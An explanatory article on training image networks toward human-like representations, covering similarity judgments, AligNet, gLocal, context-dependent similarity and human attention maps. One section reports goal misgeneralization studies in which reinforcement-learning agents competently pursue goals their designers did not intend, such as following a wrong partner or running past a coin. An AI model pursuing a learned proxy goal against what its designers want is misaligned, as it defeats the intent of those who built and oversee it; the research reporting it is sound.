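# Training Neural Networks Toward Human-Like Representations

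## Human-like representations and why train for them

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes these parameters step by step to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the network's answers are from the ones its designers supplied. For an image classifier, the supplied answers are usually labels such as "dog" or "car". These labels do not specify how the network should reach its answer, or show that a dog has more in common with a fish than with a car. Since the late 2010s, some researchers have therefore also trained networks on measurements of how people, or in some studies animals, respond to the same material. These measurements include similarity judgments, attention maps, eye movements, written reasons and recordings of brain activity. The researchers hope that a network that organizes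 its inputs more as people do will also fail less often when conditions change.

### Representations and similarity matrices

When a network processes an image, each of its internal units takes on a value. The pattern of these values is the network's representation of the image. Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*, treat this pattern as a list of features. One of the networks they studied produces 4,096 features per image in its last hidden layer. Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, describe the same idea geometrically. Each image is a point in a space of many dimensions, and images that the network treats as similar lie close together. A brain has representations in the same sense, but researchers can only measure them with instruments such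 as scanners or infer them from behaviour.

Researchers compare how people and networks relate images to one another, because nobody can match 4,096 artificial units one by one with brain cells or thoughts. For example, an experiment might use two photographs that each show a dog on a city street, one of a fish in water, and one of a car on a street. People rate how similar the images in each of the six pairs are, and the experimenter calculates the same six similarities from the network's features. Each set of numbers fills a similarity matrix, a table with one row and one column per image. The numbers below are invented, and each cell gives the human value first and the network's second.

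| | Dog 1 | Dog 2 | Fish | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dog 1** | 1 / 1 | 0.9 / 0.9 | 0.5 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.5 |
| **Dog 2** | 0.9 / 0.9 | 1 / 1 | 0.5 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.5 |
| **Fish** | 0.5 / 0.1 | 0.5 / 0.1 | 1 / 1 | 0.1 / 0.1 |
| **Car** | 0.1 / 0.5 | 0.1 / 0.5 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 1 / 1 |

People and the network both group the dogs together, but people place them nearer the fish, which is also an animal, while the network places them nearer the car, which is also on a street. The correlation between the two sets of six values is 0.4, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall in exact proportion. Such a score measures representational alignment, the degree to which two systems treat the same inputs as similar or different. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), a review across cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning, applies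 the term to any two information-processing systems, such as two people or a person and a monkey.

Researchers calculate the network's similarities between images in several ways. Peterson and his co-authors put the features into a matrix F, with one row per image, and compute S = FFᵀ. The similarity of images i and j is the sum, over all features, of the feature's value for i times its value for j. Other researchers use the cosine, which divides this sum by the product of the two feature vectors' magnitudes.

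Similarity judgments take more work to collect from people than from a network. Peterson's group used 120 photographs in each of six categories, or 7,140 pairs per category, and collected ten similarity ratings for each pair on a scale from 0 to 10. Many later studies use odd-one-out judgments, in which a person sees three images and picks the one least like the other two. Given the first dog, the fish and the car, the people in the table would pick the car and the network would pick the fish.

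People also disagree with one another, which limits how well any model can score. If seven people in ten reject the car and three reject the fish, a model that gives a single answer can match at most 70% of them. The limit over a whole dataset is called the noise ceiling. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) puts it at 66.67% for THINGS, a large collection of odd-one-out judgments on which guessing would score 33.3%. A model that scores 60% has therefore achieved about four fifths of the possible improvement over guessing.

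### Why many solutions fit the same data

The network in the example gave weight to the street, and real classifiers do much the same. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes classifiers that recognize cows well as long as the cows stand on grass. Most training photographs of cows show pasture, so a network can score well by detecting grass. Grass is then a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in training but that the designers did not mean the network to use. A photograph of a cow on a beach exposes the shortcut because it has no grass to detect. The change from pasture to beach is a distribution shift, a difference between the data a network was trained on and the data it is later given. Test photographs from the original collection would not reveal the problem, because they also show cows on grass.

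Labels alone cannot determine which rule a network should learn. Geirhos and his co-authors show this with a toy task of telling stars from moons. In their training images, the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, the moons appear at the top left or bottom right, and the moons are smaller. A network can therefore classify the images by shape, number of white pixels or location, and all three rules work equally well on new images of the same kind. A simple fully connected network learned to use location. A convolutional network could not have learned this rule because it applies the same detectors across the whole image.

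This difference between the two designs is a difference in inductive bias, the set of assumptions that makes some solutions easier to learn than others. Geirhos and colleagues trace it to the architecture, the training data, the loss and the optimization procedure. Shah, Varma and colleagues explain in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that two parameter settings can both perform well on the training data but differ on the test data, and that which one training produces depends on inductive bias and on chance, such as the random starting values. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) documents cases in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and genomics where models with equally strong scores on held-out data behaved very differently in deployment.

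More data of the same sort often doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because grazing cows do stand on grass. Designers can add photographs of cows on beaches, but only if they already suspect that the network is relying on the grass. Human judgments might help with shortcuts that nobody has thought of. When people judge a cow in a field and a cow on a beach to be similar, their judgment gives the network information about backgrounds, even if nobody has identified the problem.

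### The loss and its weight

The usual way to bring in such information is to add a second term to the loss:

L = L_task + λ·L_human

The task loss, L_task, measures errors on the task, such as wrong labels. The human-alignment term, L_human, penalizes departure from the human or animal data, and λ sets its weight. *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines* (Li, Brendel and colleagues, 2019) used a loss of this form, with α in place of λ, and recordings from the visual cortex of mice. Its second term compares two similarity matrices, one from the network and one from a model of the mouse neurons. A simplified version adds up the squared differences between the matrices. In the table above, four of the six pairs differ by 0.4, so the penalty is 4 × 0.16 = 0.64.

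At each training step both terms affect the same parameters, and λ sets the weight of the second. The two kinds of data need not cover the same images. Li's group, for example, alternated batches of labelled pictures with batches of picture pairs that the mice had seen. At λ = 0 the human data have no effect. When λ is very large, the labels have little effect, and the network may reproduce the similarity matrix but classify badly. Small human datasets pose another risk. Lampinen and Greff report that powerful vision models tuned directly on THINGS, which covers only a few thousand images, immediately overfit and lose many of their earlier skills. Their remedy, AligNet, uses a model of human judgments to generate many more of them.

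The useful values of λ lie in between, where the human term can change which solution has the lowest total loss when task losses are close. Suppose a rule based on the background has a task loss of 0.02 and a human penalty of 0.64, while a rule based on the animal has 0.03 and 0.14. Without the human term, the background rule's loss is lower by 0.01. With it, the animal rule has the lower total once λ exceeds 0.01/0.50, or 0.02. The closer two solutions are in task loss, the less weight the human data need. Li and colleagues describe their aim this way, as creating an inductive bias towards more robust inference.

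The arithmetic holds only if the human penalty separates the two rules, and it may not. If every cow that people judged also stood on grass, their judgments are as ambiguous as the labels. The penalty also acts only on the layers it compares, so a network could arrange those layers much as people would and still use the traces of background left in them to choose its answer. The equation also doesn't depend on where the target comes from. *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (2024) keeps the same loss but replaces the neural similarities with similarities calculated from image pixels. A gain in robustness after training with this loss is therefore not yet evidence that the biological data were responsible.

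### Three claims that need separate evidence

Accounts of this work tend to conflate three claims: that the network organizes inputs as people do; that it is more robust to noise, tampering or distribution shift; and that it pursues what people intend.

Whether human-like organization makes a model more robust is an empirical question, but researchers have often assumed that it does. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023) notes that many studies pursue alignment on the intuition that it improves performance. However, according to the 2023 review by Muttenthaler and colleagues, models that recognize objects better often agree less with human judgments, and one line of work found a U-shaped curve, with highly aligned and highly misaligned models both learning new categories from few examples better than those in the middle. The review also lists cases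 in which training for alignment improved performance.

A model's good behaviour is equally weak evidence about how its representations are organized. The Max Planck Society's *Does AI perceive and make sense of the world* describes a comparison of people and models based on about five million odd-one-out judgments. People relied mainly on what an object is and what they know about it, whereas the models relied more on visual properties such as shape and colour, even when they seemed to recognize objects as people do.

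Goal misgeneralization falls between problems of robustness and problems of intent. It occurs when a system learns a goal that earns good results in training, then competently pursues that goal in new situations where it is no longer what the designers wanted. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) likens this to a classifier's use of unreliable features. Shah and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order, and during training it could follow an expert that knew the order. The researchers then replaced the expert with a partner that always took a wrong order. The agent skilfully followed the partner past the obstacles and was penalized repeatedly, although the reward had been correct throughout training and the agent could observe the penalties. When the researchers instead flipped the agent's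 view upside down, it got stuck, a failure of capability that did less damage.

Robustness in the ordinary sense would have helped with the flipped view, but it might not help with the misplaced goal and could make matters worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with an internal model of what its actions will cause. If the agent's internal measure of reward is systematically off, a better model of consequences makes it more competent at pursuing the wrong goal.

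Human-like organization does not close this gap by itself. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a game-playing agent rewarded only for collecting a coin, which was usually at the end of the level during training. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Such an agent could represent coins exactly as people do and still run past them. Robbins, in *AI's vision problem*, warns against confusing representational alignment with value alignment, which means making systems pursue the outcomes people intend. The review by Muttenthaler and colleagues is more hopeful, suggesting that human-like structure might at least prepare a model for more targeted interventions on its values.

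### From comparison to training target

Training networks toward human-like representations grew out of attempts to measure how alike representations are. In 2008 Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and his colleagues showed monkeys and humans the same pictures and compared the similarity structure in their visual cortex, meaning which pictures produced similar activity. They found that the structure matched across the two species. From 2014 onwards researchers made the same kind of comparison with deep networks. In one early test, the networks predicted activity in a late stage of the visual system better than 36 other models did. Other studies used the networks to predict how typical or memorable people find an image.

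Peterson and colleagues found that their networks gave a fair first approximation of human similarity ratings but missed the clear grouping into kinds in those ratings. To correct this, they fitted a weight to each feature, leaving the network unchanged, and the reweighted features explained nearly twice as much of the variation in the ratings. The weights were specific to their domain, so a set fitted to fruits did not work for animals. Two years later, Li's group put its mouse data into the training loss, so that the similarity target could reshape the features during learning.

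Larger networks do not necessarily become more human-like without training for it. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) found that, among the vision models of its time, size and architecture had essentially no effect on agreement with human responses, while training data and objective mattered much more. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* reports a newer argument that models come to share one way of representing the world as they grow more powerful. Even if that is true, models could agree with each other without agreeing with people, so their agreement with people has to be measured separately.

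### The steps of the task

Anyone who wants to train a network this way has to choose a signal (whose responses, of what kind, to which inputs), a loss that penalizes departures from it, and a measure of whether the representations have moved. They then have to test the network on data that differ from the training data in a known way, preferably one that breaks a suspected shortcut. They also need a control, because an extra loss term can help for reasons unrelated to its content. When Li and colleagues shuffled their neural similarity matrix, the network still gained some robustness to noise, though less than with the real one. The last step is to measure the drawbacks, which in that study were a small loss of accuracy on clean images and roughly double the training time, not counting the resources needed to record from the mice.

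## Training on human similarity judgments

### From judgments to a loss

In the odd-one-out task, a person who rejects one of three images also chooses the other two as the most similar pair. Each choice gives information about three cells of a similarity matrix, and researchers can turn it into a loss almost directly. The main collection of such choices is THINGS. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues, 2023) describes it as 4.70 million judgments that 12,340 people made online about 1,854 objects, each shown in a single photograph. These objects can form about 1.06 billion triplets, so the judgments cover less than half a percent of them. The triplets combine objects at random, and most contain three unrelated things, such as a canoe, a lizard and a chair. People's choices on them depend mainly on broad categories,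 such as animals or vehicles, and reveal little about finer differences, such as those between breeds of dog.

A network's features give three similarities for a triplet, one per pair. To compare these with human choices, researchers convert them into probabilities with the softmax function. For images i, j and k, the probability that i and j are the most similar pair, and hence that k is the odd one out, is

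p(i, j) = exp(S_ij) / [exp(S_ij) + exp(S_ik) + exp(S_jk)]

Suppose a network's similarities are 2.0 for a dog and a fish, 0.5 for the dog and a car, and 0.3 for the fish and the car. Their exponentials are 7.39, 1.65 and 1.35, which add up to 10.39. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives probabilities of about 0.71, 0.16 and 0.13, so the network gives the car a 71% chance of being the odd one out.

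The simplest loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the person's choice. If the person rejects the car, the loss is −ln 0.71, or 0.34. If the person rejects the fish, it is −ln 0.16, or 1.83. These labels are called "hard" because they treat one person's choice as the only right answer. If a triplet has only one judgment, the loss keeps falling as the network becomes more certain of that choice, even where other people would have disagreed.

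A loss with "soft" labels compares the network's probabilities with the proportions in which people choose. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Suppose that 80% of people reject the car, 10% the fish and 10% the dog. The divergence is then

0.8 × ln(0.8/0.71) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.16) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.13) ≈ 0.022

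The loss is zero when the similarity of the dog and the fish exceeds each of the other two similarities by ln 8, or about 2.08. The loss rises again if the gap grows larger, so training no longer pushes the network to be more certain than people are.

### Fitting a transform to the judgments

The earliest methods left the network unchanged and fitted a new way of calculating similarity from its features. In the feature weighting that Peterson and colleagues introduced, the similarity of images i and j is

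s_ij = Σ_k w_k f_ik f_jk

where f_ik is the value of feature k for image i and w_k is that feature's weight. With thousands of weights to fit and only a few thousand rated pairs per category, overfitting was a serious risk. The researchers therefore added a penalty on large weights and tested the result on pairs that they had left out of the fitting.

The results depended heavily on whether the photographs in these test pairs were new. For cars, the share of variation in human ratings that the similarities explained rose from 51% to 79% on new pairs of old photographs, but only to 58% when the photographs were new too. For furniture, it rose from 19% to 67% and 35%, respectively. Anyone claiming that a transform has captured human similarity should therefore state whether the test images were new. Fitting the weights to all six categories at once eased the problem of weights that worked for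 only one category, and raised the explained variation from 30% to 60%.

Attarian, Roads and Mozer (2020), in *Transforming Neural Network Visual Representations to Predict Human Judgments of Similarity*, questioned whether it makes sense to weight features one at a time. A classifier's last step only takes weighted sums of its features. One could rotate the whole feature space and reverse the rotation in that last step without changing any of the classifier's answers. There is thus no particular reason why a single feature should correspond to something that people notice, such as the shape of a beak. The group instead fitted a full matrix W, so that

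s_ij = z_iᵀ W z_j

where z_i is the list of features for image i. This allows the method to strengthen or weaken any combination of features.

They tested it on judgments of 208 bird photographs. People saw one bird and chose which of two others was more like it. Guessing would predict half of these choices. The network's original features predicted 67.8%, a version of Peterson's method 78.0%, and the best full matrix 90.3%. The researchers found little sign of overfitting on new comparisons, even though the largest matrices had about 16.8 million entries fitted to some 90,000 comparisons. Accuracy was lower for new photographs, as it had been in Peterson's experiments.

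### gLocal and the protection of local structure

A transform that predicts human judgments well can still make the features less useful for other tasks. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and their co-authors showed this with CLIP, a family of models trained to match images with their captions. They first fitted a "naive" transform, which minimizes the odd-one-out loss on THINGS with only a general penalty against large values. In one large CLIP model, it raised odd-one-out accuracy from 46.7% to 60.1%. But when they used the transformed features to learn new classification tasks from five labelled examples per class, average accuracy fell from 67.7% to 47.6%.

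The cause was a loss of local structure, meaning the arrangement of images that are already close together. For each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs, the researchers found the nearest neighbour in the original feature space. Only 12.2% of the photographs kept the same nearest neighbour after the naive transform. THINGS contains little information about fine distinctions, so a transform fitted only to THINGS can scramble them without raising its training loss.

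Their remedy, the gLocal transform, has three terms:

(1 − α)·L_global + α·L_local + λ‖W − w̄I‖²

L_global is the odd-one-out loss. For L_local, the method converts each ImageNet image's similarities to all the others into probabilities, once with the original features and once with the transformed ones. The loss grows as the two sets of probabilities diverge, and close neighbours dominate it because the softmax gives them most of the probability. The last term keeps W close to w̄I, a matrix that would only rescale the features, where I is the identity matrix and w̄ is the average of W's diagonal entries. α sets the weight of local structure relative to the human judgments.

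With the same CLIP model, gLocal kept the nearest neighbour for 76.3% of images. Odd-one-out accuracy was again about 60.1%, but classification accuracy after five examples per class rose to 69.9%. The two transforms agreed equally well with people yet differed by 22 percentage points in classification accuracy, so an alignment score alone is a poor guide to what a network can do. gLocal also improved anomaly detection, the task of recognizing images that do not belong to a given class, raising the average score from 90.2% to 95.2%.

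However, networks trained only to classify ImageNet improved on two tasks that involve broad categories but hardly at all on the others. Muttenthaler and colleagues conjecture that a linear transform can only bring out concepts that the features already contain, and that these networks may lack some of the concepts people use.

### How AligNet works

AligNet, which Muttenthaler and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, goes further by changing the network's parameters. A teacher model of human judgments labels new triplets for training the student network.

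The teacher is a large image-and-caption model, SigLIP-So400m, with a linear transform fitted to THINGS. The transform resembles gLocal's but has no separate local term, and it uses soft labels, which give a probability for each of the three possible answers to a triplet. THINGS generally has only one person's answer for each triplet, so the researchers estimated these probabilities with VICE, a statistical model that gives each object's position on a set of dimensions and the uncertainty of each position. They drew 50 possible sets of positions, calculated the three probabilities from each set, and averaged them across the sets. The transform raised the teacher's accuracy on THINGS from 44.2% to 61.7%.

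The researchers then passed about 1.28 million ImageNet photographs through the teacher and clustered them by the similarity of their transformed features. To make a triplet, they took two images from one cluster and a third from another. They generated ten million triplets this way and recorded the teacher's three probabilities for each. Nobody had judged these triplets, so humans influenced them only through the teacher's transform.

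In the last step, called distillation, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. The loss is again a KL divergence, with the teacher's probabilities in place of the human proportions. The student's similarities are first divided by a "temperature" of 100. At this temperature, similarities of 200, 50 and 30 would give the probabilities of 0.71, 0.16 and 0.13 from the example above. The full objective is

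L_AligNet + λ‖θ − θ*‖²

where θ stands for the student's current parameters and θ* for their values before this training. There is no classification loss. The second term instead penalizes movement away from the starting parameters, in order to preserve what the student learned earlier.

Training students through a teacher appears to work better than training them directly on human judgments. Students trained directly on THINGS scored lower on THINGS itself than students trained with AligNet, and in almost all cases they lost accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs from one example per class. The number of triplets does not fully explain the difference. Students kept most of AligNet's benefit for classification when the researchers cut its ten million triplets to as few as 100,000, far below the 4.70 million human judgments. The researchers suggest that the soft labels and the choice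 of triplets may matter more. Triplets drawn at random from ImageNet worked considerably worse than those drawn from clusters, which supports the second suggestion.

### Agreement with human judgments

The main experiments covered seven student models whose original training varied, including training on class labels, on captions and on images alone. Before AligNet, they scored between 34.8% and 51.2% on THINGS, where guessing gives 33.3%. Afterwards, they scored between 59.4% and 62.5%, against a noise ceiling of 66.67%. The scores were much closer together after AligNet, so the models' original training had little effect on their final agreement with people.

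Most THINGS triplets test only broad distinctions, so the researchers collected a new dataset called Levels. It contains the judgments of 473 people on ImageNet photographs, with five people judging each triplet. Coarse-grained triplets show images from three different categories, and fine-grained triplets show three images from the same category. Class-boundary triplets show two images from one category and one from another. The table gives the percentage of triplets on which each model made the same choice as most of the five people. It also includes Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model that handles both images and text, tested without further training.

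| Triplets | Students before | Students after | Agreement among people | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse-grained | 35–57% | 66–69% | 62% | 61% |
| Fine-grained | 41–63% | 59–63% | 66% | 61% |
| Class-boundary | 70–94% | 93–94% | 89% | 90% |

The largest gains were on coarse-grained triplets, as expected from a method based on THINGS. Most students also improved on fine-grained triplets, but the best student, DINOv1, scored 62.9% both before and after AligNet training. The Levels photographs come from the same collection as AligNet's training triplets, so the test does not establish how the students would handle less familiar kinds of images.

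Two of the students' scores in the table are higher than the agreement among people because the researchers calculated the two numbers differently. They compared each person's answer with the majority answer of the other four people, but compared the models' answers with the majority of all five. Suppose that four people reject a canoe and one rejects a lizard. Each of the four agrees with the majority of the others, and the fifth person does not, so human agreement on this triplet is 80%. A model that rejects the canoe scores 100%. Human agreement is therefore not a ceiling here, because a model can predict the most common answer more reliably than a typical person gives it. On THINGS, a model has to match individual answers, so even one that always predicted the most common answer would be wrong whenever a person gave a different one.

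Results from an older dataset show that the coverage of the human data matters. On the 0-to-10 ratings from Peterson's group, AligNet improved agreement with people for animals and cars, but had no clear advantage over other ways of transforming the features for fruits, furniture and vegetables. Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that this is because animals and vehicles are more common in THINGS.

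The group also examined whether the students were uncertain about the same triplets as people. They measured a model's uncertainty by the entropy of its three probabilities, which is highest, at about 1.10, when all three are equal, and is 0.80 for probabilities of 0.71, 0.16 and 0.13. They used response times as a sign of human uncertainty. People took a median of 2.0 seconds on class-boundary triplets and 3.3 seconds on coarse-grained ones. Before AligNet, the correlation between the models' entropy and people's response times on coarse-grained triplets was at most 0.18. Afterwards it was about 0.5 according to the paper's main text and about 0.4 according to its supplement. The students had never received response times, so this agreement is not a direct product of the training target. But response times are only a rough measure of uncertainty. Their correlation with how much people disagreed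 on the same triplets was 0.33.

### Effects on classification and robustness

To test whether the new organization was useful, the researchers froze each network and trained a simple linear classifier on its features. In the hardest test, the classifier received one labelled example per class. Across ten datasets and four models, AligNet improved accuracy in 32 of 40 cases. The largest relative gain was on a dataset of cat and dog breeds, where DINOv2's accuracy rose to 2.7 times its earlier value. Students whose teacher had not been trained on the human data showed much of the same improvement, so human judgments do not explain all of the one-shot gains.

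AligNet also improved every model on all four BREEDS benchmarks, where the training and test images show different subtypes of each class. In the features of ViT-B, a network trained on ImageNet labels, photographs of lizards originally lay close to those of some plants and fruits with a similar texture, colour or background. After AligNet, they lay close to those of other animals. This may explain the improvement, because a classifier that learns "animal" from a lizard is then more likely to recognize a dog as an animal too.

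On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that models tend to misclassify, accuracy rose for all the models in the main experiments, by up to 9.5 percentage points. On blurred or noisy photographs and on sketches and sculptures, average accuracy rose slightly, but the SigLIP students became slightly less accurate. SigLIP 2, a newer and stronger model, gained little or nothing on this group of tests and lost accuracy on some. This makes sense if AligNet mainly improves how a network relates categories, which does not help much when the network cannot make out the object.

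To separate AligNet's contribution from that of earlier training, the researchers also trained a network with random starting parameters on the AligNet triplets alone. It came close to the other students on THINGS and BREEDS, which both depend on broad categories. But with one example per class on ImageNet, it reached about 27%, compared with 56% for a SigLIP student of the same size. The synthetic judgments were enough to teach the broad organization of categories, but a network still needed ordinary training to distinguish them in detail.

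### When similarity depends on context

All the methods so far aim for one fixed similarity per pair of images, but people judge the same pair differently in different circumstances. Attarian and colleagues found that their model predicted choices in their bird data better when the similarity of bird A to bird B could differ from that of B to A. They compare this to a person who finds North Korea more like China than China is like North Korea, because the first comparison draws attention to leadership and the second to size. A standard similarity matrix cannot represent this difference because it has the same value for both directions. Peterson and colleagues had also noted that some features should matter more when people compare only fruits or only furniture.

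Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, give an example with pictures of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A model with fixed similarities chose the dog as the odd one out, since the other two are vehicles. With a picture of a deer as context, humans chose the canoe, since the other two pictures contain animals.

Their method lets the context image change how the model compares the other three. It first applies a linear transform to each image's features and scales the result to length one, giving x̃. A small additional network then turns the features of the context image c into a matrix A_c, and the similarity of images i and j in that context is

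s(i, j | c) = x̃_iᵀ A_c x̃_j

In a simplified example with invented values, images have only two features, one for animals and one for vehicles. The dog is (1, 0), the canoe is (0, 1) and the cart is (0.6, 0.8). Without context, the cart's similarity is 0.6 to the dog and 0.8 to the canoe, so the dog is the odd one out. If the deer doubles the weight of the animal feature and halves that of the vehicle feature, the similarities become 1.2 and 0.4, and the canoe is the odd one out. The real model has 768 features and can reweight combinations of them, but the matrix selects at most 32 directions for comparing the images. Two penalties in the loss discourage the transform and A_c from moving far from the original features and similarities.

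The training data came from an earlier experiment in which people saw a central image surrounded by eight others and chose the two most like it. Born and colleagues made six triplets from each trial by combining the two chosen images with each of the six rejected ones. The central image was the context, and the rejected image was the odd one out. After filtering, they had about one million triplets for training and 126,000 for testing.

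The experiment used three networks, each in its original form and in its AligNet version. AligNet alone raised accuracy on the new task from 38.6% to 57.9% for ViT, from 47.1% to 57.1% for SigLIP and from 53.6% to 57.7% for DINOv2, even though it had not used any judgments from this experiment. Fitting a context-independent transform to the new data added at most about two percentage points to the accuracy of the AligNet versions, while the context-dependent matrix raised it to between 67.2% and 68.7%.

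Across all six networks, the context-dependent model scored about 7 to 10 percentage points higher than the context-independent one. The paper's abstract reports a relative improvement of up to 15%, but the detailed results include one of 17.4%. Much of what people do in such a task therefore seems impossible to capture with any fixed set of similarities, including AligNet's.

The way the researchers built the triplets makes the size of the gain harder to interpret. A person who sees a horse-drawn cart in the centre might choose a horse and a wagon because each resembles the cart, even if the two don't seem similar to each other. The conversion nevertheless treats them as the most similar pair, an assumption that Born and colleagues list among their limitations. The conversion also means that the "correct" odd one out is always an image that the person did not choose as similar to the central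 one. A model that receives the central image therefore has information about the correct answer that a context-independent model lacks, which may explain part of its advantage. The experiments measured only how well the models predicted human choices, not whether context-dependent similarities help a network classify new images or avoid shortcuts.

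## Training image models on human attention maps

A human attention map gives each region of an image a value for how much it matters to a person doing a particular task. It can therefore show which part of a photograph the person relied on, which a similarity judgment cannot do because it compares whole images. If people recognize cows by their heads and a network relies on the grass, the two maps will differ, and a loss term can penalize the difference even on ordinary photographs of cows in fields.

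### How researchers collect the maps

Many studies of image classifiers use maps from ClickMe, an online game that Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Learning what and where to attend*. A player is shown a photograph and the name of the object in it, and paints over the parts most informative for recognizing the object. The round ends when a neural network identifies the object from the painted parts alone, or after seven seconds, and quicker rounds earn more points. The game's 1,235 players produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 ImageNet photographs. They mostly painted animals' faces and vehicle parts such as wheels and cockpits.

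To check that these regions matter to people too, the researchers briefly flashed partly hidden images and asked viewers whether each contained an animal. Viewers who saw the regions ClickMe players prefer reached their best accuracy with 6% of the pixels visible. Another group, who saw the regions people look at when they have no task, needed the whole image to reach its best accuracy.

Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, showed people a blurred image with a question and its answer, and asked them to sharpen the regions that would help someone answer it. The resulting attention maps depended on the question. People sharpened the floor when the question was about the type of surface, and the player and the racket when it was about which game was being played. Other people who saw only the sharpened images answered 78.7% of the questions correctly,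 compared with 80.0% for the original images.

Eye trackers record where people look while they do the task. Eye tracking takes no extra effort from the person, but it requires special equipment, and people also look at things that have nothing to do with their decision.

Linsley and his co-authors also trained a network on their ClickMe maps. The network had attention modules, which strengthen or weaken the activity at each location, and training penalized differences between the modules' values and the maps. The error rate on new images fell from 53.9% to 49.3%. A network trained with simple boxes around the objects did worse, which suggests that the detail in the maps was useful. However, the maps did not help an ordinary network without attention modules.

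### Importance maps from gradients

Gradients give an importance map for any network that standard methods can train. The map's value at each pixel is the derivative of the network's score for a class with respect to that pixel, which measures how much the score would change if the pixel changed slightly.

Suppose an image has two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and a tiny network with weights w₁ and w₂ calculates the score

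f = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)²

If both pixels are 1, w₁ is 1, and w₂ is 2, the derivatives are 2w₁(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) = 6 for the first pixel and 2w₂(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) = 12 for the second, so the second pixel is twice as important to the network.

If people consider only the first pixel important, training has to reduce the second pixel's importance, which is 12. The derivative of that importance with respect to w₂ is 2(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) + 2w₂x₂ = 10, so lowering w₂ by 0.1 reduces the importance by about 1. This is a second derivative, taken first with respect to a pixel and then with respect to a weight. Ordinary training uses only first derivatives, so a penalty on gradient maps adds computation to each training step.

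### The neural harmonizer

Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, built such a penalty into a training method called the neural harmonizer. Its loss is

L = λ₁ Σᵢ ‖z(Pᵢ(g))⁺ − z(Pᵢ(φ))⁺‖ + L_CCE + λ₂ Σⱼ θⱼ²

where g is the network's gradient map and φ is the human map. L_CCE is the usual classification loss, and the last term discourages large parameters θ. Three operations prepare the maps for comparison:

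- Pᵢ produces the map at scale i. The first scale is the full map, and each later one is a blurred and smaller copy of the one before.
- z subtracts the map's mean and divides by its standard deviation, because numbers of clicks and sizes of gradients have no common unit.
- The ⁺ sets negative values to zero, so that only regions of above-average importance count.

The coarse scales reward a network for getting closer to the right place. In a simplified example with four regions in a row, people click on the regions 6, 2, 0 and 0 times. Network A has importance values of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, and network B has 0.1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. After standardization, the human map becomes (1.63, 0, 0, 0), A's becomes (0, 0, 0, 1.73) and B's becomes (0, 1.73, 0, 0). Both networks are 2.38 away from the human map, although B's peak is right next to the human one and A's is at the other end. When neighbouring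 regions are averaged in pairs and the coarser maps are standardized, B matches the human map exactly, while A is 1.41 away.

Training used all ImageNet training images but left out the first term for those without a ClickMe map.

### Accuracy and agreement with human maps

Fel's group first compared 84 existing networks with the ClickMe maps. They calculated the rank correlation between each network's maps and the human ones as a percentage of the noise ceiling (the agreement between groups of people). DenseNet121 scored highest, at 38%. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, scores fell as accuracy rose. ConvNeXt, the most accurate at 85.8%, scored 22%, about the same as a network that classified only 63% of images correctly. Half of the networks scored no higher than a single average of all the human maps, which mostly reflects that objects tend to be near the centre of an image.

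Harmonized training improved both agreement with human attention maps and accuracy. For ViT, agreement rose from 28.7% to 72.6% and accuracy rose by 4%. VGG16 and ResNet50 also improved on both, while EfficientNetB0 agreed much better with people but was hardly more accurate. The loss rewards agreement, so the rise in accuracy is the more interesting result, although random attention maps have worked as well in other experiments.

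Classifiers newer than those in the 2022 comparison showed a similar pattern. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) examined hundreds of networks, including some from 2023 that were more accurate than people on ImageNet. Agreement with ClickMe was highest for a ResNet50 trained to resist images altered to mislead it, and dropped sharply among more accurate networks. Among those more accurate networks, training data and training method no longer predicted agreement.

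Fel and his co-authors offered two explanations for the decline. Accurate networks might have found useful features that people do not use, or they might be exploiting shortcuts and labelling errors in ImageNet. Comparing the maps cannot distinguish between these explanations, because useful features and shortcuts can both lie outside the regions people paint.

The decline also depends on what a network is trained to do. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained networks of the same design both to classify images and to model which images are likely to occur, varying the mix of the two objectives. Agreement with ClickMe was highest for an intermediate mix, even though the training included no human maps. Both later studies concern image classifiers, so they do not show how the large multimodal models of 2026 would score.

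### When an agent copies a symptom

Focusing on the wrong features can do more damage in imitation learning, where an agent learns to act by predicting what an expert did in each situation. The simplest form, behaviour cloning, treats the expert's actions as labels. The agent may then rely on something that accompanies an action without causing it, an error known as causal confusion.

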